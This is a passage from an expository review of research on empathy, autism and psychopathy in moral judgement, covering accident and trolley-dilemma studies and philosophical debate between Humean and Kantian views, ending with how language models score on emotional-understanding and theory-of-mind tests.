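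Later results have been mixed. Buon, Dupoux and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Causal and Intentional Judgments in Moral Reasoning*, replaced the stories with wordless cartoons of an attack, an accident or a coincidence. Autistic adults judged the victim's suffering and its cause much as non-autistic adults did, and had only subtle difficulties in judging intention and blame. The harsher judgement of accidents may therefore depend partly on having to work out a character's belief from a paragraph of text. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* (Indrajeet Patil and colleagues, 2016) treats the harsher judgement as established but cites a contrary result from Sandra Baez and colleagues.

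Harsh judgments of accidents also occur outside autism. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports that young people raised in institutions judged accidental harm more harshly than failed attempts to cause harm, the reverse of the usual pattern. Those with weaker perspective-taking tended to judge accidents most harshly. This supports the idea that difficulty with perspective-taking, whatever its cause, makes accidents harder to forgive.

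*Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) tested the second prediction in a Wisconsin prison. The study compared 20 men who scored 30 or more on the Psychopathy Checklist with 25 who scored 20 or less. The two groups had nearly identical average IQs. Each man read 48 stories and rated the acts, again from 1 to 7.

| Version | What Grace believes | What happens | Men low in psychopathy | Men high in psychopathy |
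|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless act | Sugar | Friend is fine | 6.02 | 6.17 |
| Accident | Sugar | Friend dies | 3.84 | 4.63 |
| Failed attempt | Poison | Friend is fine | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Deliberate harm | Poison | Friend dies | 1.40 | 1.37 |

The figures are averages over all the stories, of which Grace's is one example. The groups differed only on accidents, which the men high in psychopathy found more permissible. The difference was about *d* = 0.59, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Unlike many researchers in this field, Young and colleagues tested directly whether the difference between the groups depended on the combination of intention and outcome, and it did (p = .02).

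This interaction is the best evidence in the study, because the difference on accidents alone is borderline significant (p about .05). That difference becomes far more significant when Young and colleagues treat the 48 stories as the cases, but this analysis shows only that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual stories. It doesn't test whether the result would hold for another 20 prisoners. Across all 64 men tested, including those with scores in between, the correlation between psychopathy and leniency about accidents was 0.22 and not significant.

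Young and colleagues suggest that the men high in psychopathy were lenient because the victim's suffering did not trouble them. The ratings in the table only partly support this. When Grace means no harm, the friend's death lowers the rating by 2.18 points among men low in psychopathy and by 1.54 among men high in it, which fits the explanation. But when Grace means to kill, the death lowers the rating by almost the same amount in both groups, 1.01 points among the low scorers and 1.03 among the high scorers. If the high scorers were untroubled by the victim's suffering, the death should have affected their ratings less here too. Ratings of deliberate harm are close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference, but the other explanation that Young and colleagues consider seems just as good. People with psychopathy tend to ignore information that conflicts with what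 they are already attending to, so these men may have paid less attention to the outcome once they had read that Grace meant no harm.

Young and colleagues place autistic people at one end of a range, people with psychopathy at the other and everyone else in the middle, but the position of the middle depends on the control group. Averaged over accidents and harmless acts, male prisoners low in psychopathy rated innocent agents 4.93 and those high in psychopathy rated them 5.40. The non-autistic volunteers in Moran and colleagues' study rated them 5.54. Compared with these volunteers, the men high in psychopathy look ordinary and the other prisoners look harsh. The comparison is rough because Young and colleagues simplified some of the wording and used more stories. Testing the contrast between autism and psychopathy therefore requires a study in which autistic people, prisoners and people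 from the general population all read the same stories.

Even then, opposite scores on this task would not be a double dissociation, which requires two tasks. Both scores could reflect a single difference in how much weight people give to outcomes relative to intentions, with more weight in autism and less in psychopathy. People can also forgive for different reasons. A man may forgive Grace because he understands how the label misled her, or because he doesn't much mind that her friend is dead.

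Questions about physical harm may also be a poor test of moral judgement in people with psychopathy, because everyone learns that killing and injuring are wrong and can give the expected answer from memory. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separates acts that injure people from acts that frighten them. Volunteers with more psychopathic traits were more willing to accept causing fear, but did not differ in the same way on physical harm. This result fits Blair's account better than most findings on moral judgement, because it concerns the victim's distress.

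### Killing one to save five

In two moral dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man, although both acts kill one person to save five.

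Philosophers call an answer utilitarian if it favours the act that saves the most lives, and deontological if it follows a duty such as not killing. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that the thought of pushing someone to their death causes an emotional reaction strong enough to outweigh the number of lives saved. If so, people with psychopathy should be more willing than others to push.

In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and healthy people. The three groups answered in much the same way. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but do not care, which became a popular summary of the subject. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) put the correlation between psychopathy and moral judgment in the 2010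 study at 0.02, based on 32 offenders. A study of that size would miss a correlation of 0.16 about six times out of seven.

That figure is the average Marshall and colleagues found for dilemmas when they pooled the research. They also included tests of moral reasoning based on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg. In these tests, people decide, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and are scored on their reasons instead of their decision. Appeals to human rights score higher than appeals to self-interest.

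| Studies | Samples | Pooled *r* |
|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas and reasoning tests | 27 | 0.14 |
| Dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning tests | 11 | 0.10 |
| Published studies | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | 0.03 |

A positive correlation means that people with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers or less advanced reasons. The overall correlation of 0.14 comes from 4,376 participants and corresponds to 2 per cent of the variation. Results differed greatly between samples, ranging from −0.33 to 0.29 across four samples in a single paper by Guy Kahane and colleagues. Published studies found a clear link and unpublished ones almost none, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). The true average may well be lower than 0.14.

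Marshall and colleagues rightly treat this figure as evidence against a pronounced moral deficit, but it is hard to read as a measure of any deficit because it counts every utilitarian answer as atypical. Most people approve of pulling the switch, and many philosophers think pushing the man is also right. Total psychopathy scores may also hide opposite effects here, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four facets of the Psychopathy Checklist predicted people's decisions in different directions.

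A method called process dissociation helps to show what a utilitarian answer means. Researchers add dilemmas in which the harm would bring little benefit, such as torturing someone to find a paint bomb rather than a real one. Both a concern for consequences and a dislike of causing harm are reasons to refuse here. In the usual dilemmas, where the harm saves lives, only the dislike of causing harm is. If R₁ is the share of low-benefit harms that a person rejects and R₂ the share of life-saving harms that the person rejects, then

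U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ ÷ (1 − U)

U estimates how much a person judges by consequences, and D estimates how much they reject harm when consequences don't settle the matter. Suppose Ann rejects 90 per cent of the low-benefit harms and 60 per cent of the life-saving ones, while Bill rejects 60 and 30 per cent. The usual dilemmas include only life-saving harms, and on those Bill looks much more utilitarian because he accepts 70 per cent and Ann only 40. But U is 0.30 for both, while D is about 0.86 for Ann and 0.43 for Bill. Bill accepts more sacrifices because he minds causing harm less, and he is no more interested in saving lives than Ann is.

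People with psychopathic traits seem more like Bill. In 2018 Paul Conway and colleagues found that people with stronger antisocial traits, including psychopathy, were less inclined to reject harm but no more concerned to save lives. In 2015 Kahane and colleagues had found that people who approve of sacrificing others in dilemmas, the utilitarian choice, don't show more impartial concern for humanity elsewhere, for instance by giving more to distant strangers.

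Studies of how autistic people judge moral dilemmas have had conflicting results. Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and colleagues found in *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* (2013) that autistic adults gave utilitarian answers more often than controls and reported weaker emotional reactions. The autistic adults who gave these answers also did worse on tests of perspective-taking.

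In Patil and colleagues' study, autistic participants gave about as many utilitarian answers as controls. The researchers suspected that two opposite influences had cancelled out, so they analysed autistic and alexithymic traits together. People with more alexithymic traits gave more utilitarian answers, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim, while people with more autistic traits gave fewer, apparently because the situations caused them more personal distress.

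This would help explain why studies disagree, since a group with a lot of alexithymia would look more utilitarian than a group with little. It also fits the low concern and high distress that many autistic people report. However, the opposite effects appeared only when Patil and colleagues adjusted each set of traits for the other, so other researchers need to replicate them.

Alexithymia may also affect moral judgment differently in autism. In 2015 Rebecca Brewer and colleagues asked people how acceptable it would be to say things that would upset or frighten someone. Alexithymia predicted the answers of non-autistic people but not those of autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia, who seemed not to base their answers on the emotion each statement would cause. They may have used rules instead, since an autistic man who can't tell what he feels about pushing someone off a bridge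 can still believe that killing is wrong.

### Which component matters for which judgement

In the general population, concern is the part of empathy most clearly related to how people answer sacrificial dilemmas. In 2013 Gleichgerrcht and Liane Young gave people the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and dilemmas like the switch and the footbridge. Those who approved of the sacrifice even when it meant direct physical harm reported less concern than others. Concern was the part of the questionnaire related to their answers, which suggests that a general tendency to become upset does not explain the result.

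Conway and Bertram Gawronski used process dissociation in the same year and found that people who reported more concern or more perspective-taking rejected harm more strongly. Neither trait was related to how much people based their judgments on consequences, which depended more on how much they enjoyed thinking hard. Low concern therefore makes people less reluctant to harm the one but doesn't make them more eager to save the five.

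In 2018, Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. One scale measures willingness to harm some people for the sake of others, and the other measures the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, including that of strangers abroad. People high in concern scored lower on the first scale and higher on the second, while people high in psychopathy showed the reverse. Concern is therefore not simply opposed to utilitarianism, since refusing to push the man and wanting to help people far away both involve caring what happens to someone.

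All these studies measured empathy by self-report, so they can't rule out that the ability to take another's perspective affects how people judge dilemmas. There is little reason to expect an effect, though, because the stories state what will happen to everybody, and participants don't have to work out what the man on the footbridge would think.

There is stronger evidence that perspective-taking matters when people judge accidents, including an experiment on the brain. The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, is active when people think about beliefs. Moran and colleagues cite a study in which people with more activity there blamed others less for accidents. In another study they cite, researchers disrupted the region with magnetic pulses, and participants then gave less weight to what the agent had believed. The second study is better evidence than a correlation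 because the researchers changed the activity themselves. But the region also helps to direct attention, so the pulses may have affected more than perspective-taking.

The reaction to the harm, the other half of the judgement, probably depends more on emotion sharing. In a 2017 brain-scanning study, Patil and colleagues found that people judged agents more severely if brain regions involved in responding to pain were more active while they read about the victim. If psychopathy reduces emotion sharing, it should therefore make judgements of accidents more lenient. However, brain scans can't easily distinguish concern for the victim from sharing the victim's suffering, and concern might have the same effect on judgement.

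Understanding an intention may not be enough to judge it normally. Young and colleagues describe people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who judged accidents as others do but found failed murder attempts more permissible than most people do. Moran and colleagues think that these patients knew what the agent intended but had no emotional reaction to it. If so, condemning Grace for a failed poisoning requires understanding her plan and feeling some horror at it. The men high in psychopathy condemned failed attempts as strongly as other prisoners did, which suggests that they either felt enough horror or had learned the right answer another way.

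Neither cognitive nor affective empathy, as researchers have measured them, looks essential for telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Autistic children who fail false-belief tests can make the distinction, and offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they made it. Children may need some response to others' distress to learn the distinction, as Blair proposed, but an adult who learned it late or by instruction could still pass a test of it, so adults' results can't show how they learned it.

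The standard claim therefore best fits judgments of accidents, where it predicts that the two groups will make opposite errors, as the first studies found. It fits judgments of dilemmas less well, because these depend on empathic concern, which people with either condition tend to report less of. The autistic adults in Patil and colleagues' study still gave ordinary answers, perhaps because distress and respect for rules made up for their lower concern.

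### Knowing and being moved

Cima and colleagues say that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care, but their experiment tested only whether they know. Similar answers to dilemmas are evidence of similar knowledge. To show that someone doesn't care, researchers have to find out how that knowledge affects the person's choices.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 French students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits made no difference to what the students thought acceptable, but those with more of these traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the person. Nearly nine in ten of the students were women, and few can have been very high in psychopathy. Saying what they would do is also still a judgement of a sort,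 about themselves.

In 2009 Andrea Glenn and colleagues measured how strongly people hold to moral rules by asking them online how much money they would want for doing things such as kicking a dog or cheating at cards. Those with more psychopathic traits were willing to break moral rules of every kind for less money. They also rated harm and fairness as less relevant to deciding whether something is wrong, so the difference was not only in motivation. When Marshall and colleagues pooled six studies, they also found that psychopathy correlated negatively with concern about harm (−0.26) and fairness (−0.17).

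Those correlations are larger than the one for dilemmas, but they don't clearly separate knowing what is wrong from caring about it. A man who says that suffering is "not very relevant" to right and wrong may not see why it should count, or he may know that it counts for everyone else and be reporting his own indifference.

People high in psychopathy might misjudge society's standards, or know them and reject them. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate these possibilities by asking some American online workers whether they personally found each act acceptable, and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy knew the usual standards and merely rejected them, psychopathy should have been related only to the personal answers, but it seemed to be related to both. People high in psychopathy may therefore have a slightly inaccurate idea of what others consider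 wrong, as well as different standards of their own. They could also have assumed that most people secretly think as they do.

Answers to hypothetical dilemmas are a poor guide to action. A prisoner who gives ordinary answers to trolley dilemmas shows that he understands the question, but his answers reveal little about what he would do. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that a cage of five mice was about to receive an electric shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a cage with one mouse. The participants did not know that no mouse would be shocked. Their answers to written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

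Everyone has some gap between what they judge to be right and what they are motivated to do. People who think they should give more to charity often don't, but that doesn't mean they lack moral knowledge. Psychopathy would be distinctive if the gap were so wide that moral knowledge barely motivated people. Evidence from large groups suggests a milder difference, in which moral reasons tend to count for less. None of these studies measured how guilty participants felt after doing something they had judged to be wrong.

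Researchers have mostly found the opposite difficulty in autism. The autistic adults who blamed Grace more than most people would were not indifferent to her friend's death. An autistic person who makes the same mistake in life may be angry with someone who meant no harm, and a clear explanation of what that person believed might be enough to change the judgment. It is much less obvious what explanation could help someone who already agrees that an act is wrong and does it anyway.

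## What philosophers infer from the contrast

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality comes from feeling or from reason. David Hume thought that people approve and disapprove of actions because they respond to one another's feelings, a capacity he called sympathy. Immanuel Kant thought that moral requirements come from reason and bind people whatever they feel. Philosophers call Hume's modern followers sentimentalists and Kant's followers rationalists.

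Both sides want to know what makes someone a moral agent, meaning a person who can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Most people can both feel and reason, so it is hard to tell which ability moral agency depends on. Psychopaths appeared to be able to reason but to lack feeling and morals. This seemed to settle the question in favour of Hume, who based morality on feeling, until philosophers began to read about autism.

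### The argument and its key word

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autistic people have impaired empathy, yet they have moral concern.
2. People with psychopathy understand others, but they too have impaired empathy, and they lack moral concern.
3. Both groups have impaired empathy and only one lacks moral concern, so moral agency must rest on something other than empathy.

"Empathy" means one thing in descriptions of autism and another in descriptions of psychopathy. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, compares the descriptions that philosophers rely on. Robert Hare, who developed the Psychopathy Checklist, writes about people who can't appreciate the feelings of others and hurt them without concern. Uta Frith writes about autistic people who have difficulty adopting another person's frame of mind. Hare describes a lack of emotional response,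 while Frith mainly describes a problem with perspective-taking.

The argument is much weaker if "empathy" has the same meaning throughout. If it means perspective-taking, people with psychopathy supposedly have it, so the two groups no longer share a deficit. It follows only that being good at perspective-taking doesn't make someone moral, which few sentimentalists would deny. If it means emotion sharing, the claim about autism is doubtful, since the pooled results of experimental tasks are compatible with no deficit. If it means concern, the first premise comes close to contradicting itself, unless autistic people's moral concern is for something other than the people affected.

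To refute the view that moral agency requires empathy, a philosopher also needs a moral agent who has no empathy, not just impaired empathy. A group that scores half a standard deviation below average doesn't provide such a person, because nearly everyone in it has some empathy. Shaun Nichols, a philosopher sympathetic to Hume, holds that a minimal grasp of other people's minds is enough for moral judgement, and most autistic people in these studies easily have that much.

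"Moral concern" is ambiguous too. In the lecture notes *Autism and Sociopathy* (2009), Richard Holton sets out two ways to read the contrast. Both groups may understand morality equally well but differ in motivation, or they may respond to others in the same way, with only autistic people understanding how moral rules differ from conventions. The experiments on moral judgement fit the first reading better, because offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they could pick out moral wrongs.

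### Reverence for reason

Jeanette Kennett brought autism into the debate with *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002). She accepted that autistic people and people with psychopathy both lack empathy, which she took to be imagining oneself in another person's position and catching the emotion that results. But she argued that many autistic people still see that other people's interests give them reasons to act, just as their own do, though they may find it hard to work out what those interests are. Kennett called the motive to act on such reasons "reverence for reason" and thought that people with psychopathy lack it. On this view, empathy is useful for learning about others, but it isn't what makes someone a moral agent.

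Scholten van Aschat (2025), in *Modern sentimentalism is generally 'Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes'*, explains that in Kennett's later work the phrase refers to a disposition to treat moral considerations as reasons. Kennett does not mean awe at the moral law, though the phrase suggests it. People with this disposition feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their principles. Kennett thinks that autistic people feel this discomfort strongly and that people with psychopathy hardly feel it.

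Kennett's evidence comes largely from autobiography. Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she kept a mental library of "videotapes" of how people behave and replayed them to predict what someone would do. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, described meeting a person who was sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what. Kennett takes this to show that Sinclair wanted to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be.

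Bollard objects that neither case reveals a motive. Grandin's library is a way of finding things out, and a swindler could keep a similar one. Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, as Kennett says, or to do what people normally do, or to comfort someone after being moved by the tears. Only the first motive would be reverence for reason.

The sentimentalist Michael Slote favours the second explanation. According to Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, Slote suspects that the people in Kennett's examples mostly wanted to fit in or to please those around them. The charity experiment by Keise Izuma and colleagues counts against this as a general account, since the autistic adults, unlike the other participants, did not give more when someone was watching. But it doesn't help decide between duty and kindness as motives, because either could lead a person to give in private.

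Kennett's argument therefore depends on the claim that autistic people act well without feeling for others, which the evidence doesn't support. Young autistic children helped an adult who was struggling with a simple task, and it is unlikely that they did so because they had reasoned that it was their duty. The inference from consistency is also weak. Even if people with psychopathy behave inconsistently because they don't respond to moral reasons, it doesn't follow that people who behave consistently do respond to them, since people can be consistent in ways that have nothing to do with morality, such as always catching the same train.

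### A liking for order

Victoria McGeer offered a different explanation of that consistency in 2008. According to Christian Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, she argued that many autistic people follow rules because they need order in a confusing world, often without much grasp of what the rules are for. This account is closer to Hume than to Kant because a strong desire for order is a feeling, but it allows feelings other than empathy to support morality.

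McGeer also suggested that three kinds of concern can ground human moral agency: compassion for others, concern with social position and structure, and a "cosmic" concern with one's place in the larger order of things. People can be different kinds of moral agents depending on how these concerns develop. McGeer thought that not all three operate in psychopathy.

Kennett replied that McGeer's cosmic concern might be Kant's rational disposition, the wish to act in ways one can make sense of. Heidi Maibom doubted that a passion for order has much to do with moral action, and thought that concern with social structure could explain it anyway. The most serious difficulty is that a passion for order need not lead to moral action. It could make someone keep a promise, alphabetise a bookshelf or enforce a cruel law to the letter, so McGeer has to explain why autistic people so often settle on rules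 that protect others.

Her account requires autistic people to value rules because they are rules. This fits well with the finding that autistic adults rate breaches of convention as more serious than other adults do. But the same adults distinguished moral wrongs from broken conventions on all the usual questions, which they shouldn't do if they treat all rules alike. Nobody seems to have tested whether the autistic people who most like order also have the most moral concern.

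McGeer's claim about psychopathy is harder to assess. Alice Jones and colleagues found that boys with psychopathic tendencies cared more than other boys about being "boss", which is a concern with social position. McGeer could answer that wanting to be on top differs from caring how a group is organised, but she would then need to say how to measure the difference.

Strictness about rules may have moral advantages. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that autistic people generally care about justifying what they do, but depend less than others on the approval of people around them when making particular judgements. If everyone else in an office starts falsifying expense claims, a colleague who keeps pointing to the rule may be the only one behaving well.

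### Autism as evidence for feeling

In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith stated the puzzle as four claims that can't all be true together:

- Empathy is the only source of morality.
- People without empathy should therefore have no morality.
- Autistic people lack empathy.
- Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett and McGeer both rejected the idea that empathy is the only source of moral agency. De Vignemont and Frith instead questioned the claims about autism. They pointed out that some autistic people may be able to empathise, and that it wasn't clear whether autistic people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The first doubt has held up fairly well, but later studies have greatly weakened the second.

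De Vignemont and Frith also distinguished between an egocentric stance, which relates another person to oneself ("she is angry with me"), and an allocentric stance, which considers that person independently of oneself ("she has quarrelled with her sister"). The distinction allows for an autistic man who has firm general views about how people should treat each other but still overlooks the person in front of him.

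If autistic people share others' feelings and people with psychopathy don't, the contrast supports Hume. Elisa Aaltola defends this "empathy thesis", that affective empathy is necessary for moral agency, in *Affective empathy as core moral agency* (2014). Bollard takes a position between Hume and Kant. Kant said that people have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, and should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them. Bollard therefore suggests that affective empathy makes people notice when duty applies, so someone who isn't moved by a neighbour's pain may never ask whether to help.

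Both proposals depend on emotion sharing being intact in autism and badly impaired in psychopathy, but neither claim is well established. The results for autism range from large deficits to large advantages, and the reduction in psychopathy is modest in Campos and colleagues' meta-analysis and close to nothing by Larsen and colleagues' count. Bollard also relies on the Multifaceted Empathy Test as evidence that autistic adults have normal affective empathy, although the version in question was designed to measure concern.

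Concern for others fits the contrast between psychopathy and autism better than emotion sharing does. Driver argues that Hume's followers should welcome this, because what matters to them is that people care about one another, not that they catch one another's emotions. A doctor sorting casualties after a train crash has to suppress emotion sharing to function, and nobody thinks the doctor a worse moral agent for it. Driver adds that people also care about caring, and can notice when they feel more for a friend than for a stranger in greater need, and correct for it. She thinks autistic people can do this too, but often lack information about what others want.

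This is the most believable version of the sentimentalist reply, and autistic adults' generosity to strangers gives it some support. But if caring about others is part of being a moral agent, then "moral agents care about others" is nearly true by definition and does not need evidence from psychopathy or autism.

### Faulty practical reasoning

Sentimentalists who cite psychopathy as evidence for their view must assume that people with psychopathy reason normally. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that these people have impaired practical reasoning, the kind used to decide what to do, and that rationalists can therefore explain immorality in psychopathy as well as sentimentalists can.

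Bollard's own description of psychopathy gives this some support. It includes an inability to set realistic goals, stick to them or consider consequences, which often harms the person himself. A man who wants to stay out of prison but steals a car on the day of his release has failed to do what his own goal requires. For Kant that is a failure of reason, and someone who can't apply reason to his own future can hardly be expected to apply it to other people's interests.

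Maibom's argument requires both that people with psychopathy reason badly about what to do and that this is why they treat others badly. The first claim is plausible, though partly true by definition, since impulsiveness and irresponsibility add to a person's score on the checklist. The second has much less support. Bad planning may explain why someone steals a car better than it explains why they don't care about the owner. Many people, including many with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, plan badly, act on impulse and regret it, and they aren't indifferent to others. In Nero and colleagues' study, only meanness independently predicted how steeply generosity fell. Disinhibition, the trait closest to poor self-control, did not.

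A rationalist could reply that ignoring someone's pain is itself irrational, but *On Rational Amoralists* contends that calling people who do so irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If irrationality means failing to pursue one's own ends, many callous people aren't irrational. If it includes failing to treat other people's pain as a reason, the rationalist has assumed what Hume's followers dispute.

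Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, advises rationalists to argue differently. He thinks the evidence suggests that psychopathic immorality comes from a deficit in feeling, but that feeling may be part of how people respond to reasons. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made poor decisions although their intelligence was intact, apparently because the prospect of loss no longer felt bad. If reasoning about one's own life requires feeling, then the lack of feeling in psychopathy favors neither rationalism nor its rival.

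### Rules backed by feeling

Nichols accepts part of Blair's account of how other people's distress teaches children not to hurt them, but objects that feeling bad about something doesn't amount to judging it wrong. A girl may cry as hard when she stubs her toe as when her brother hits her, and a brother who responds to crying would feel bad both times, though only the hitting is wrong. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarize the objection as a failure to distinguish the bad from the wrong.

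In *Norms with feeling* (2002), Nichols therefore proposes that moral judgement needs both a set of rules about what people may not do, which he calls a normative theory, and an emotional response to the kind of thing the rules forbid. Hitting provokes such a response and wearing pyjamas to school doesn't, which is why people think a teacher can permit the pyjamas but not the hitting.

If Nichols is right, any rule backed by strong feeling should seem to hold regardless of authority, even if it protects nobody. He tested this with disgust, using a story about a dinner guest who spits into a glass of water before drinking from it. Participants tended to think this was wrong even if the host allowed it, much as they would with hitting. People who were less easily disgusted were more willing to accept the host's permission.

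According to Metapsychology's review of *Sentimental Rules*, Nichols's later book, his theory holds that feelings help to determine which rules a society has, but that a moral judgement is about the content of those rules, not the speaker's feelings. Two people arguing about whether a lie was wrong can therefore be doing more than reporting different emotions.

The story of James and Tammy supports Nichols against Blair. Tammy had broken no rule, and James's tears alone weren't enough to make most of the children who heard the story blame her.

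Psychopathy supports the theory much less. Nichols took Blair's results from 10 prisoners to show that people who lack the feeling can't tell moral rules from conventional ones, and argued that this threatens rationalism. Kennett (2006) replied in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* that rationalism is compatible with the evidence. A larger study by Aharoni and colleagues has since weakened that evidence. The theory loses its most dramatic illustration, but it can survive because its support from disgust doesn't depend on psychopathy.

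### Selective reading

Much of this debate rests on a few striking studies and cases. Philosophers use them to argue that people with psychopathy aren't morally responsible for what they do, usually on the grounds that we shouldn't blame people for ignoring reasons they can't grasp. In *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, Jalava and Griffiths (2017) examined four sources of data used in this argument, including case studies, and concluded that several philosophers had systematically misinterpreted or simplified the findings. They thought that philosophers may have picked up the habit from social scientists.

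Bollard's paper is careful, but it calls the dissociation between cognitive and affective empathy in psychopathy "definitively borne out" on limited evidence. Its evidence that psychopathy leaves perspective-taking intact is Blair's small 1996 study and the observation that people with psychopathy manipulate others. Its evidence that they feel nothing includes a boast by the serial killer Ted Bundy and an offender who compared hurting people to squashing a bug. Such quotations are memorable because they are extreme, and people who enjoy shocking an interviewer may not be reliable about their own feelings.

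Philosophers have also generalized about autistic people from the recollections of Grandin and Sinclair, who are unusually articulate adults, even though many autistic people speak little or not at all. Kennett and several philosophers who replied to her assume without argument that autistic people lack empathy.

Jalava and Griffiths have their own position in this dispute. They also co-authored Larsen and colleagues' review, so the two works aren't independent. A selective reading of the evidence doesn't show that people with psychopathy are fully responsible, only that philosophers can't assume they aren't. In a later paper, Maibom similarly warns against quick conclusions about empathy, moral judgement and responsibility, but maintains that philosophers can still learn a lot from psychopathy.

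### Learning morality and using it

Even if better studies found a perfect double dissociation in adults, that wouldn't show what moral judgement requires, because a capacity can be important for learning something and unimportant afterwards. For example, children normally learn to speak by listening, but a woman who goes deaf at forty can still talk. Someone who studied only her might conclude that hearing has nothing to do with speech.

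People could need emotion sharing to learn moral judgement but not to exercise it later. A boy may need to feel bad when his sister cries in order to learn why hitting is wrong, yet at thirty he may condemn an assault while feeling very little. If so, an unfeeling adult who judges well doesn't refute the Humean view that children need feeling to learn moral judgement. Likewise, an adult with psychopathy who judges badly doesn't show that each judgement needs a feeling at the time, because a lack of feeling may have impaired his moral learning in childhood. Reichlin describes Nichols's appeal to concern as an explanation of how people acquire the capacity for moral judgement, and tests of adults bear on that only indirectly.

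Brain injury offers a rough way to separate the two. Adina Roskies, a philosopher, argued in 2003 that adults with ventromedial damage keep their moral beliefs but lose the motivation to act on them. Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that Roskies relied mainly on one patient, known as EVR, who had only reasoned about what other people should do. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike most patients injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral questions as well as behaving badly. This is consistent with the damaged region mattering more for learning morality than for remembering it. But the study described only two people, and damage to that region affects planning and learning from punishment as well as feeling.

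Children may also learn the same thing in different ways. A deaf child can learn to sign, and an autistic child who misses the late smile and the catch in the voice may learn from explicit explanations what hurts people and why it matters. Driver calls the usual path through emotional contagion a contingent feature of human development. If she is right, the autistic adult in the philosophers' argument shows that one route to moral agency requires little perspective-taking, but doesn't show what most people's route depends on.

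Some sentimentalists say that moral judgements partly consist of emotions. In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) finds no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient for moral judgement, and argues that even showing both wouldn't establish the sentimentalists' claim. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for people to make moral judgements but isn't part of those judgements.

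## Where language models fall

Psychopathy and autism involve differences of degree in empathy, so neither gives philosophers a clear case of understanding without feeling. Language models look like a better candidate. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of human writing to predict the next piece of text. Companies then train it further to answer people as a helpful assistant. Models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can often identify grief or shame from a few lines of someone's writing, but there is no clear sign that they feel anything.

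Researchers have given language models many of the tests they give people. Psychologists designed those tests for humans, so the same score can mean something different for a model.

### Working out what people think and feel

Language models now tend to outscore people on tests of emotional understanding. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five standard tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the original validation studies. Such tests mostly reward knowing what people typically feel in a given situation, which models have had plenty of opportunity to learn from human writing.

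Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, tested 11 models in 2024. GPT-4o got 80 per cent on a test of emotional understanding, while psychology students in Sydney had averaged 71. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got full marks on stories about white lies, double bluffs, misunderstandings and persuasion. Williams and Rosman conclude that the best models outperform humans on these stories, but the humans were children, and the highest-scoring group was eight years old. On photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40, against 67 for a group of Master's students.

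Both good and bad scores on theory of mind tests can give a false picture of a language model's abilities. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests but had trouble recognising when a character had committed a faux pas. Further tests suggested that it could make the inference but avoided committing to an answer. LLaMA2 beat people only on the faux pas test, apparently because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant, which happened to be the right answer.

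A model can also pass a familiar test but fail when a detail changes. In one false-belief story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, since she can't see inside, believes the label. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to stories like this, such as making the bag transparent. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 often passed the original version but failed when the woman could see the popcorn.

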